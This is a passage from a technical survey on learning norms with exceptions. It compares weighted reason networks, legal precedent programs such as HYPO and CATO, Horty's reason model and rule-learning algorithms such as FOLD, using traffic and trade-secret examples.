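Under all four, an undercutter with any positive weight reduces the reason's weight to zero. Modifiers and undercutters can have modifiers and undercutters of their own. For example, the solid line could be a reason against crossing, the van could undercut that reason, and the bus could undercut the van's effect, restoring the reason to full weight.

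### Estimating the weights from decided cases

To estimate the weights, Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with ten candidate sets of weights, with every weight at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Score each set by the number of decided cases it gets right.
3. Keep the better sets and replace 40% of the population with new ones, each of which combines parts of two parents.
4. In each new set, change one randomly chosen weight to a random value.
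5. Repeat for 100 generations, or until a set gets every case right.

The algorithm was tested on artificial cases. For each run, a program generated a random network of reasons and modifiers with five options, drew 500 cases from it and calculated the permissible options in each. The algorithm received 200 of these cases, without the weights, and had to predict the permissible options in the other 300. With the additive formula, it got about 90% right when the network had 50 reasons and modifiers, and more than 80% when it had 100.

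In another experiment, each training case had up to a 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced by a random one. They also tried setting all weights to 2.5 instead of learning them.

| Formula | Learned weights | Learned with 40% noise | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| Mixed 1 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Mixed 2 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 72.5% |

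The choice of formula had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 92.7% and 95.7% even when the algorithm used a different formula from the one that had generated the cases.

The last column is the most informative. Knowing which facts are reasons and which modify or cancel them is enough to get most cases right before any learning. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate that good weights contribute 30 to 40 percentage points, but the differences in the table are only 22 to 28 points. The robustness to noise is also less surprising than it looks, since random errors have no consistent direction. Real errors are often consistent, for instance if everyone in a town crosses the solid line on the same stretch of road.

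The algorithm does not learn the network, and Alcaraz and colleagues have no new method for obtaining it. They suggest asking experts, such as professional ethicists. In the driving example, an expert would have to specify that a van cancels the ban and that a bus restores it, and the algorithm would learn only the numbers from the data.

### Do learned weights repeat the faults of a flat cost?

If lawmakers repeal the permission to pass obstacles, an engineer can delete the network's link from the van to the ban, and the ban applies again without new demonstrations. The network also distinguishes a cancelled reason, whose weight is zero, from an outweighed one, whose weight is still positive. The owners of Super Servant 2 owed damages because their duty had been outweighed, not cancelled. A program could use the remaining weight to detect such debts, but the model of Alcaraz and colleagues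 does not yet use it.

But a prohibition that can be outweighed is open to the same trade-offs as a penalty. Suppose the solid line has weight 3 and saving time has weight 1. Add an impatient passenger at 1.5 and a late appointment at 1, and crossing wins by 3.5 to 3 on a clear lane, although no exception applies. The decided cases may not show how easily the prohibition can be outweighed. If they include only the line and the wish to save time, a weight of 2.9 for saving time fits them as well as a weight of 1, but at 2.9 any further reason to cross weighing more than 0.1 is enough to outweigh the line.

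Permissions are also hard to represent in the model. Once the van has cancelled the ban, saving time gives crossing the higher score, so under the model the driver must cross and may not wait, whereas Rule 2 only permits crossing. The model can represent such a permission only as an exact tie, and learned weights will rarely produce a tie unless no reasons remain on either side.

The algorithm is also unlikely to correct an expert who lists a false exception, because an undercutter has its full effect at any weight above zero, and a weight drawn at random between 0 and 5 is almost never exactly zero.

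### Learning which cases attack which

Other researchers learn the attacks from decided cases. In abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, a method from 2016, every decided case becomes an argument for its own outcome. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) explains that each case is an exception to the cases it attacks, and that a new case attacks any that are irrelevant to it. The method then computes the grounded extension.

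Suppose the default is that crossing is forbidden, and the program has two decided cases:

- Van: crossing permitted.
- Van and bus: crossing forbidden.

The case with more facts is the more exceptional one, so nobody has to write the exceptions or rank them. Here, "van and bus" attacks "van", which attacks the default. In a new case, if a driver is behind a van on a clear road, "van and bus" is irrelevant and crossing is permitted. If a bus is coming, "van and bus" is relevant and reinstates the default.

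The method keeps an irrelevant detail as a condition of an exception until another case shows that it doesn't matter. If the only permitted crossing took place in the rain, the program does not apply it to a dry day, because the precedent contains a fact that the new case lacks. A second permitted crossing on a dry day would extend the exception. But the program also needs cases in which someone has judged crossing to be forbidden, and demonstrations of acceptable driving don't provide them, because a driver may wait behind a van out of patience even when crossing is allowed.

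The original method handles only two outcomes and treats all features as equally important. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, give each case and each attack a numerical strength, add support between cases with the same outcome, and learn the strengths by gradient descent. Their follow-up, *Deep Arguing* (2026), uses larger neural networks and a smaller selection of representative cases. They tested it on six tabular and three image data sets. On all but one, its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 100) was at most 1.3 points below that of a comparable neural network. The exception was a chess data set, where it scored 76 and the network scored 82. The 2025 version ran out of time on five of the six tabular data sets.

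None of these data sets concerns norms, and "exceptional" means something different in *Deep Arguing* than in law. The program learns to rank cases by how far they depart from the data's average in whatever features help it classify them. In one example, it learned to treat pictures of ships as more exceptional than pictures of trucks, although a ship is not an exception to any rule about trucks. If such a program learned from traffic cases, an engineer would still have to check whether each attack matched an exception that the law recognizes.

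## Legal reasoning from precedents

When a court recognizes an exception to a rule, it usually explains why. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the decision becomes a precedent that later courts have to respect. Researchers in AI and law have built programs that argue from precedents since the 1980s, and they have since formalized what a precedent requires of later courts. Their results are useful for learning norms because a court decision includes the winning reason, whereas a demonstration shows only what somebody did.

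### HYPO's dimensions

Cases can be legally similar but have little else in common. In one famous series of decisions, judges likened a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn to a car, because all were dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared everyday descriptions would miss this similarity. HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, instead compares cases along dimensions. A dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case that ranges from values favoring one side to values favoring the other.

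HYPO deals with American trade secret law, under which a company can sue someone who misuses its confidential information. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon lists the program's 13 dimensions. One is the number of outsiders to whom the company disclosed the secret, with a higher number favoring the defendant. Another ranks the company's security measures on an eight-point scale. Some dimensions can help only one side. For example, the company's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant.

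Dimensions suit exceptions that depend on degree. American police often need a warrant for a search, but they may search a car without one if they have probable cause and the search is urgent enough. Bench-Capon describes this exception with two dimensions, urgency and privacy. An extreme value on either one can decide the case. An immediate threat to the president's life might justify a search no matter how private the place is. In less extreme cases, a court has to balance the two.

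With enough precedents, a statistician could fit a boundary between the searches that need a warrant and those that don't. But HYPO had 13 dimensions and only 33 cases, and fitting a boundary would have taken hundreds or thousands. Lawyers don't reason that way either, and Rissland and Ashley wanted to model how they do. HYPO therefore uses precedents to construct arguments for both sides, in three steps. For USM Corp v Marson Fastener, a dispute about the manufacture of rivets, they could go like this:

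1. The plaintiff, USM, cites a similar case that the plaintiff won, Space Aero v Darling.
2. The defendant distinguishes that case, which means pointing out a difference that makes it a poor guide. USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the plaintiff in Space Aero had not. The defendant also cites two counterexamples, similar cases that defendants won.
3. The plaintiff rebuts. USM can distinguish the counterexamples, or show that its weakness is not fatal by citing a plaintiff who disclosed just as much and still won.

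HYPO ranks one precedent as a closer match to the new case than another only if the first shares every dimension that the second shares with the case, plus at least one more. Space Aero shares three dimensions with the new case, and Automated Systems, one of the counterexamples, shares only two. HYPO does not rank Space Aero as closer, because at least one of those two dimensions is not among Space Aero's three. Ranking precedents this way does not require deciding how much each dimension is worth, but it leaves many precedents unranked.

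### Rules, factors and issues

Trade secret law grew mainly out of court decisions, whereas tax law starts from a statute. CABARET, a program by Rissland and David Skalak, uses both a statute and court decisions to reason about the American tax deduction for a home office. It represents the statute as if-then rules and uses the decisions when a term in a rule needs interpretation. One part of the program reasons with rules and another with cases, and a shared agenda determines which runs next. Because the rules show which term is in dispute, CABARET can ignore differences between cases that affect only other terms. The Queensland encoding of overtaking law, which reduced "can safely overtake" to a single true-or-false statement, could use precedents in the same way.

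Ashley later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which are fact patterns that favor one side of a dispute and are either present in a case or absent. It has 26 factors and 148 cases. Factors make cases easy to compare, but somebody has to decide beforehand where a dimension stops favoring one side and starts favoring the other. For example, using "oncoming traffic" as a factor requires deciding how close a vehicle must be, since a bus two kilometers away presumably doesn't count.

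When a plaintiff cites a favorable precedent, the defendant can distinguish it by naming either a factor favoring the plaintiff that only the precedent had or a factor favoring the defendant that only the new case has. Any other difference strengthens the new plaintiff's position.

CATO's factor hierarchy helps students judge how much a distinction matters. It groups factors under more abstract ones, which bear on five legal issues. Deception and invasive techniques, for example, are both questionable means of obtaining information. If the defendant in the precedent used deception and the new defendant did not, the difference is a valid distinction. But if the new defendant used invasive techniques, the plaintiff can downplay the distinction, because the means were questionable in both cases. The hierarchy also contains exceptions. An agreement not to disclose information supports the plaintiff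 unless the plaintiff later waived confidentiality, which cancels the agreement much as an undercutter would. Other conflicts have no general answer, such as when a defendant deceived the plaintiff but also worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley then turned CATO into a program that predicts who will win, called Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). It connects the five issues with a logical formula from a standard summary of American law:

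the plaintiff wins if (the information was valuable **and** the plaintiff kept it secret) **and** (the defendant used improper means **or** (there was a confidential relationship **and** the defendant used the information))

IBP uses factors and precedents to decide which side each issue favors, then applies the formula. If the only factors on an issue are weak ones, which barely change a side's chances of winning, IBP treats the issue as not raised.

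### How well the programs predicted outcomes

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on CATO's 148 cases and 36 new ones, and compared it with versions of HYPO and CATO and with several machine-learning methods. The table gives some of the results Bench-Capon reports. (He puts the total at 184 cases, but the counts for IBP and HYPO add up to 186.)

| Program | Correct, out of all cases | Cases with no prediction | Correct, when it made a prediction |
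|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91% | 1 | 92% |
| Naive Bayes, a statistical classifier | 87% | 0 | 87% |
| CATO | 78% | 22 | 89% |
| HYPO | 68% | 50 | 93% |

The best machine-learning method, a program that learned rules, got 88% right. IBP's lead over it is six or seven cases and could be due to chance. Comparing versions of IBP is more informative. A version that used only the logical formula got 73% right and made no prediction in 38 cases. Much of IBP's success therefore came from settling issues that the formula left open.

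HYPO has the worst result in the first column and the best in the last. It was not designed to predict outcomes, and it often gave no answer when its precedents supported both sides. If a coin toss decided the 50 cases it left unanswered, its overall accuracy would be about 82%. An agent that can ask for help may benefit more from knowing which 50 cases to ask about than from guessing their outcomes at slightly better than even odds.

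Later programs scored up to 97%, but on only 32 cases, because most of the original case analyses are not available to other researchers. Each case therefore changes the score by about three percentage points. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (2017) describes a program that also considers the values behind the law. The program uses weights learned from past cases to compare how a decision would affect those values with the trade-offs in precedents. It also writes out the arguments for its prediction.

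### Changing a rule while still being bound by it

These programs find good arguments, but they do not define when a court must follow a precedent. One answer is that later courts must apply the rule an earlier court laid down. But courts regularly narrow that rule when they distinguish the earlier case, and if they can change it whenever they dislike the result, it is hard to see how the rule constrains them.

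Horty (2025) illustrates the problem in the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent* with two parents, Jo and Jack, who have agreed to respect each other's decisions. Emma, who is nine, asks to stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo agrees because Emma is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks for the same thing. He has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework. Max objects that under the rule from the night before, children nine or older can watch TV.

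The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin would side with Max. On their view, a court must apply an earlier rule as it stands unless it has the authority to overrule it. The more common view lets Jack add an exception, so that children of nine or older can watch TV unless they have failed to complete their homework. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, stated two conditions for such changes:

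- The change may only narrow the rule.
- The new rule must still support the original decision, and any later decision that relied on the rule.

Jack's exception meets both conditions. A new rule that girls may watch TV would also keep Max from watching, but it would apply to a seven-year-old girl, whom the old rule did not cover. A requirement to finish dinner would narrow the rule, but Emma had not finished hers, so it would undo Jo's decision.

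The conditions explain how courts can be bound by rules they are allowed to change, but not why a court that could improve a rule in some other way should be limited to changes that meet the conditions.

### The reason model

*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) starts from reasons instead. A court weighs the reasons for each side, and later decisions must be consistent with that weighing. Jo decided that being nine outweighs an unfinished dinner. Jack therefore can't refuse Max because of the dinner, but he can refuse him because of the homework, which did not count against Emma.

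The formal version of this reason model, as Canavotto (2022) sets it out in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, has four parts:

- A fact situation X is a set of factors, each of which favors one of two sides.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side.
- A defeasible rule U → s says that reason U supports a decision for side s.
- A case consists of a fact situation X, a rule U → s whose reason U is present in X, and the outcome s.

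Each case produces a priority relation between reasons. If V is a reason for the losing side and W is a reason for the winning side, then

V < W  if and only if  V ⊆ X and U ⊆ W

The winning reason U, and any reason that contains U, outweighs every reason the losing side had in that case. A set of cases is inconsistent if it ranks a reason V both below and above another reason W (V < W and W < V). If the earlier cases are consistent, a court may decide a new case only in a way that keeps the set consistent once the new case is added.

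### Two verdicts about a solid line

Suppose a traffic court decides whether drivers were allowed to enter the oncoming lane. A van blocking the driver's own lane is a factor for the driver, and so is an ambulance trying to get past from behind. A solid line, an oncoming bus and fog are factors against. The court has decided two cases:

- **Case 1:** There was a van and a solid line. The court acquitted the driver because of the van, so {solid line} < {van}.
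- **Case 2:** There was a van, a solid line and a bus. The court convicted the driver because of the bus, so {van} < {bus}.

The second decision distinguishes the first. The court may do this because there was no bus in Case 1, so it had not yet compared a van with a bus. The rule "drivers may cross to pass a van" now has the exception "unless a bus is coming", which makes it effectively Rule 3. The court could not have reached the same verdict by citing the solid line, because that would have ranked {van} < {solid line} and contradicted Case 1.

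The two cases settle some new situations and leave others open:

| For the driver | Against the driver | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|
| Van, ambulance | Solid line | It must acquit |
| Van | Bus, but no solid line | It must convict |
| Van | Solid line, fog | Either, but a conviction must rely on the fog |
| Van, ambulance | Solid line, bus | Either, but an acquittal must rely on the ambulance and a conviction on the bus |

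The outcome in the second row depends entirely on the court's stated reason. Under the stricter a fortiori model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. Without the solid line, the new case is weaker for the prosecution than Case 2, so the a fortiori model would leave it open. The reason model settles it because the court in Case 2 said the bus was enough. Horty shows that the a fortiori model is a special case of the reason model, and van Woerkom (2025) develops a theory of a fortiori reasoning and its applications in AI and law.

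A single verdict with a reason can show a learner a priority that many demonstrations would not. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method, for example, could miss a ban that 200 drivers had obeyed. A stated reason also lets a learner ignore irrelevant details. If it rained during Case 1 and the court mentioned only the van, the learner does not need a dry-weather case to find out whether the rain mattered.

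Horty also proves that the reason model is equivalent to the view that courts may narrow rules under Raz's two conditions. This explains why courts should be limited to those changes, since they are the ones that respect the earlier weighing of reasons. On this account, a court that adds an exception is adding to a shared ranking of reasons that earlier courts left incomplete, rather than editing a rulebook.

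### Precedents that conflict

Real collections of cases are rarely consistent, because courts make mistakes, disagree or overlook each other's decisions. Once two precedents contradict each other, the original definition forbids every new decision, because none can make the whole set consistent. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker requirement that Horty had suggested, under which a court must not add any new inconsistency.

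Her example is about people who have moved to another country, Z, and want to be taxed there, against the wishes of their home country:

| Person | Factors for the person | Factors for the home country | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | Permanent job in Z | Only one month in Z | For the home country, because of the one month |
| Mrs. B | Permanent job in Z, bank account in Z | Only one month in Z | For Mrs. B, because of the job |
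| Mr. C | Permanent job in Z | Only one month in Z, house in the home country | ? |

The first two decisions conflict, since one ranks the short stay above the job and the other ranks the job above the short stay. The court must still decide Mr. C's case for his home country, because only a decision for Mr. C would create a new conflict. Such a decision would rank his job above the short stay and the house together, but the decision about Mr. A implies the opposite. Mrs. B's case doesn't support ranking the job above both, because she had no house in her home country.

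Canavotto proves that this requirement always permits at least one decision, so a court never has to decide for both sides at once. Checking a decision is also practical. With CATO's 26 factors, a program that compared every pair of opposing reasons would need about 67 million comparisons. Canavotto's shortcut uses only the reasons and facts of the precedents, and would need fewer than 300 comparisons with CATO's 148 cases.

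Sometimes a court may decide either way, but every option contradicts some precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents and has at least as much support from others. This is a sensible rough guide, but it gives ten near-identical rulings ten times the influence of one and treats a supreme court's ruling like any other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) addresses such conflicts with a logic that represents when courts made their decisions and how the courts are ranked. It adapts lawyers' maxims about later rules and higher authorities to rank precedents.

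### Learning norms one decision at a time

Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms the way common-law courts develop them. Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, describes their two examples, a childcare robot and a program that chooses who receives a donor organ. The aim is to combine the readability of handwritten norms with machine learning's ability to handle large sets of them. One program would collect individual decisions by observing people or extracting facts from documents, and another would use the reason model to work out what those decisions imply for new situations.

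In *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), Canavotto describes norms that different people build up piecemeal, in response to particular circumstances. In the childcare robot's case, Jo might decide about Emma on Monday and Jack about Max on Tuesday, and the robot would have to respect both decisions on Wednesday. Neither parent has to write a complete set of rules about television. This partly answers Hart's objection that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, because somebody can decide a new combination when it comes up.

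Thölke points out that a robot that learned from several families would encounter conflicting decisions. Canavotto's requirement would let the robot keep working despite these conflicts, but they may not be errors. If one family allows television on school nights and another does not, the robot should follow the rules of the house it is in. A collection of decisions should therefore record who made each one and where that person's authority ends.

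Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis lead AXAIS, a project that applies similar ideas to larger bodies of norms. According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, the project aims to automatically translate norms such as traffic codes into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### Who identifies the factors?

The reason model starts from a list of factors, which someone must first identify in the facts. When Brüninghaus and Ashley used another program, SMILE, to identify the factors in written case summaries, the accuracy of IBP's predictions dropped from over 90% to nearer 70%. The summaries contained no phrases that gave away the outcome, but human writers had already condensed the facts. A robot watching a family would have to identify the factors in raw video, including things that people don't mention because they take them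 for granted.

Language models may narrow this gap, and *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests how well they reason about cases already described in factors. But reading a description correctly isn't enough, because someone also has to decide which factors belong on the list, just as Hart's boy in church had to decide whether his father's left hand was important. If "fog" isn't on the list, the model treats a foggy road and a clear one as the same case, and may classify a precedent as binding when a human judge would distinguish it.

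Each factor must also favor the same side in every case, which is not always realistic. For example, rain is a reason not to cross if it hides oncoming traffic, but it could also be a reason to cross if other drivers would struggle to see a car stopped behind the van. An engineer can replace "rain" with two more precise factors, but only after noticing the problem.

Facts that hold to a degree create a further difficulty. A bus, for example, can be near or far and fast or slow. Horty's book extends the reason model to such facts, which requires a more refined ranking of reasons. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, consider this an unnecessary complication. They would use dimensions only to decide which factors are present, and then apply precedents to the factors. This approach seems well suited to a car. A neural network could estimate from distance and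 speed whether traffic counts as oncoming, and the precedents would determine what follows from that. But a court that disagreed with the network's threshold would have to correct the network rather than the ranking of reasons.

Researchers also disagree about whether precedents should constrain the intermediate steps of an argument. Suppose the court in Case 2 had reasoned that the bus made crossing unsafe, and that safety outweighed getting past the van. If fog also makes crossing unsafe, the precedent would settle the case of the van in the fog, which it otherwise leaves open. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon notes that Canavotto and Horty found some cases that are settled only with intermediate factors and some that are settled only without them. He argues that intermediate factors should explain decisions but not constrain them.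 One worry is that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths, as a light mist and an approaching bus would in this example. Defenders of the hierarchical approach reply that one can treat such a factor as a dimension with degrees.

A robot that generalizes from "bus" to "unsafe" can learn from fewer decisions, but if it is wrong about what makes crossing unsafe, every conclusion it draws from the precedent may be wrong too.

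### Verdicts without reasons

The model also needs the reason for each verdict. Bench-Capon notes that Horty does not specify how to find it, and suggests that it is often possible to discover from the text of the decision. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, whose 1998 work turned precedents into rules with priorities, avoided the problem by treating all the factors on the winning side as the winning reason. This is cautious, but it teaches much less. Suppose a plaintiff had three factors and won against all three factors that a defendant can have:

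- If the reason is all three of the plaintiff's factors together, the precedent settles only future cases in which all three are present. This is one of the seven possible combinations.
- If the court said that the third factor was enough, the precedent settles all four combinations that include it.

Demonstrations usually come without reasons, and many are not judgments about what is acceptable. For example, a driver may wait behind a van out of patience. To use the reason model, an agent needs someone to tell it whether an action was acceptable and why, as a driving instructor might. Some agents update their priorities from such corrections.

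Errors also do more harm when the agent relies on stated reasons. Methods that learn from many demonstrations can average out a few careless drivers, but a single careless explanation can lead the reason model to wrong results in a whole range of cases. If an instructor says "you could cross because of the van" when the real reason was the ambulance, the agent will conclude that any van outweighs any solid line. A later correction would reveal the conflict, but under Canavotto's requirement the wrong decision would stay in the collection and continue to support new decisions until somebody removed it.

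Thölke points out that the model is also limited to two outcomes. It can't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, so, like a yes/no constraint function, it can't identify the least bad of several violations. To do that, a robot would need further cases that compare the violations with each other, or something like the reparation chains of defeasible deontic logic.

### Cases that remain open

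Even with perfect factors and reasons, precedents would leave most comparisons undecided. CATO's 26 factors allow more than 8,000 combinations for each side, and Bench-Capon doubts that all the cases courts have ever decided would be enough to rank them. The problem is smaller in practice because many combinations never occur and each precedent settles many comparisons, but any agent would still often meet cases that its precedents do not settle.

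A flat constraint function gives a verdict or a cost in those cases too. A network trained on vans and buses will output a number for a van in the fog, but the number doesn't indicate whether any demonstrator ever faced that situation. Under the reason model, both verdicts are permitted, and the agent can identify the missing comparison, here between a van and fog. It can then ask a person about that comparison. If there is no time to ask, it can choose the more cautious option and ask later, and the answer becomes a precedent for later cases involving fog.

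## Algorithms that learn rules together with their exceptions

An agent that asks people about open cases collects verdicts, such as "permitted" or "forbidden", and a program can search them for the rules behind them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to guess from a recorded trip what the driver was allowed to do. Some algorithms use such verdicts to learn a general rule, its exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions as separate rules.

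### From examples to rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) describes it as the reverse of ordinary logic programming, which derives facts from rules. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), by Cropper, Dumančić and Evans, explains that ILP represents both examples and background knowledge as logical statements. Most machine learning represents examples as lists of numbers. For a driver, the background knowledge might include the fact that a van was parked in the lane and the constitutive norm that a parked van counts as an obstacle. The program also receives positive examples, such as lawful crossings, and negative examples, such as unlawful ones. It looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one.

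Traditional ILP systems assume that rules have no exceptions. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, illustrate the problem with the program FOIL, which has to learn what flies from examples of two birds that fly and a penguin and a cat that don't. FOIL produces the rule that anything that is neither a cat nor a penguin flies. This rule fits all four examples, but it also implies that tables fly.

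Their own algorithm, FOLD, learns the default rule first and the exceptions second:

1. Start with a rule that covers everything, and add the condition that best separates positive from negative examples. Repeat until no condition helps.
2. Collect the negative examples that the rule still covers.
3. Swap the labels, so that these become the positive examples, and learn a rule for them in the same way. That rule is the exception.
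4. If the exception covers cases it shouldn't, swap the labels again and learn an exception to it.

To compare conditions, FOLD uses a measure called information gain:

gain = p₁ × [ log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)) ]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers before adding the condition, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterward. The gain is high when a condition keeps many positive examples and removes many negative ones.

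### Ten crossings

Suppose a driving instructor has judged ten crossings of a solid line, half of them in the rain:

| Obstacle? | Oncoming traffic? | Cases in dry weather | Cases in rain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 1 | Forbidden |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Forbidden |

If FOLD has to learn when crossing is permitted, it goes through these steps:

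1. The starting rule permits every crossing, which is right in 4 cases and wrong in 6.
2. With the condition "obstacle", the rule covers 4 permitted crossings and 2 forbidden ones, a gain of about 2.9. "Rain" has a gain of 0, because 40% of crossings are permitted with or without it. "Oncoming" covers no permitted crossing at all. FOLD therefore adds "obstacle".
3. No other condition improves the rule, which still wrongly permits two crossings.
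4. FOLD swaps the labels. "Oncoming" covers both of the wrong cases and none of the four right ones, a gain of about 3.2, so it becomes the exception.

The result has two lines:

permitted(X) ← obstacle(X), not ab0(X)
ab0(X) ← oncoming(X)

The program generates the name ab0, for "abnormal". The first line is Rule 2, and the second is Rule 3's exception to it. Rule 1 does not appear, because the program treats a crossing as forbidden unless it can prove the crossing is permitted, as the British Nationality Act program did with citizenship. If lawmakers repealed the permission to pass obstacles, an engineer could delete the first line, and every crossing would be forbidden again.

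FOLD finds these layers because it doesn't allow negative conditions in the default part of a rule. If it did, it could add "not oncoming" right after "obstacle" and produce the flattened rule, with the same verdicts. A faster successor, *FOLD-R++* (2021), allows negative conditions there. *FOLD-TR* (2022) explains that a setting in FOLD-R++ called the ratio determines how many wrong cases the default part may leave for exceptions. At a high ratio, FOLD-R++ would stop after "obstacle" and learn an exception, while at a low ratio it would keep adding conditions and flatten the rule. The ratio can therefore determine whether an engineer finds a separate exception to edit.

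Even FOLD doesn't always store an exception as an exception. In another example by Shakerin and colleagues, birds fly, penguins don't, and "super penguins" do. FOLD correctly learns that penguins are an exception, but it creates a separate rule that super penguins fly. If super penguins later lost their exemption, an engineer would have to know to look for it in that separate rule.

Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995), in *Learning Non-Monotonic Logic Programs*, had already learned exceptions from patterns in the negative examples. Shakerin and colleagues write that this algorithm can learn rules with negative conclusions and uses the order of the rules as a priority relation. For the ten crossings, such a program could contain an explicit ban, a higher-priority rule permitting crossing at obstacles, and a highest-priority rule forbidding crossing into oncoming traffic. This is closer to the defeasible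 theory r1 to r3 than FOLD's two lines are. Shakerin and colleagues object that such programs don't run naturally in standard Prolog. *Learning Extended Logic Programs* uses both kinds of negation. It learns defaults from positive examples and uses negative examples to learn rules that cancel those defaults.

Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, deliberately write exceptions into the rules they limit. They translate the rules of a robot football competition into a neural network and then train it on examples. Where one rule has priority over another, they add an "unless" condition to the weaker one. A permission has no neuron of its own and is represented only by a negative connection to the prohibition it suspends.

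### How accurate the learned rules are

Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R, a version of FOLD that handles numbers, with Aleph, a widely used ILP system, on ten standard data sets. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equal on three and one percentage point behind on the other. The largest difference, 81% against 53%, was on a set of 125 credit applications, where four of the learned rules had exceptions. However, they chose some of the data sets because Aleph was known to do badly on them, and none of the ten tests the learning of norms.

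They also argue that default rules are simpler. To identify poisonous mushrooms, other ILP systems need nine rules with two conditions each, while FOLD needs only four rules. But those four rely on five more lines that define the exceptions, so FOLD's total is also nine. The number of conditions does fall, from 18 to 12.

A later version of the method, *FOLD-RM* (2022), handles more than two categories. Another, FOLD-SE, produces shorter sets of rules. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) tests FOLD-SE against its predecessor.

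### Patching a rule where it fails

With ripple-down rules, a human expert finds the exception. Paul Compton and colleagues developed the method in Sydney in the late 1980s, after struggling to maintain an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. Experts found it hard to state complete rules in advance but could easily say why a particular conclusion was wrong.

Suppose the system permits a crossing because of a van, and the instructor objects. The system displays the new case next to the one that prompted the van rule, and the instructor picks a relevant difference, "a bus is coming". The system attaches this to the van rule as an exception and checks it only when that rule applies. The other rules don't change, so the exception can't cause errors elsewhere in the system. A pathologist in Sydney used this method in the 1990s to build a system of more than 2,000 rules for interpreting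 laboratory results.

The instructor does what a court does when it distinguishes a precedent and states its reason. Because the reason is stated, one corrected case is enough, even if it was also raining, whereas FOLD needed both wet and dry cases to rule out the rain. But an expert has to notice every mistake, and may have to add the same exception in several places. For example, if drivers may also cross to pass a slow cyclist, the instructor has to teach the system the bus exception again.

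### What each layer of exceptions costs

Exceptions make rules more complicated, but they do not necessarily make them hard to learn. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, studied lists of conditions in which the first one that holds determines the verdict. The solid-line rules make a short list:

- If traffic is oncoming, crossing is forbidden.
- Otherwise, if there is an obstacle, crossing is permitted.
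- Otherwise, crossing is forbidden.

Rivest's algorithm looks for any condition under which all the examples have the same verdict, records the condition and the verdict, removes those examples and repeats. All four crossings into oncoming traffic are forbidden, so that condition can come first. Of the other six crossings, the four at an obstacle are permitted and the last two are forbidden. The algorithm starts with the exceptions and ends with the general rule, which is the opposite order from FOLD. Rivest proves that if some list fits the examples, the algorithm will find one, and will run quickly as long as each condition combines only a few features.

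Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, calculated how much harder each further layer of exceptions makes learning. A nested difference has the form c₁ − (c₂ − c₃), where each c is a set of cases. The forbidden crossings have this form, with c₁ as all crossings, c₂ as those at an obstacle, and c₃ as those at an obstacle with oncoming traffic. At each layer, their algorithm finds the smallest allowed set that contains all the positive examples, then flips the labels of the examples inside it and continues. If each allowed set is defined by a list of features that must be present, such as "obstacle and oncoming", the algorithm recovers the three layers from the ten crossings.

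They prove that if the cases come in random order, the probability of a mistake on case number t is at most

p × d / t

where p is the number of layers. The number d measures how flexible the allowed sets are, and here it equals the number of features. With ten features and one layer, 100 cases are enough to bring the bound down to 10%. With three layers, it takes 300. An exception to an exception therefore adds no more to the bound than the first exception did.

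A single chain of layers can't represent every set of norms. Suppose drivers may cross either at an obstacle or when a police officer waves them across. The two kinds of permitted crossing share no feature besides being crossings, so the smallest set containing both is the set of all crossings, and the algorithm makes no progress. FOLD and decision lists can handle this by giving each permission its own rule.

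### Why the smallest theory is hard to find

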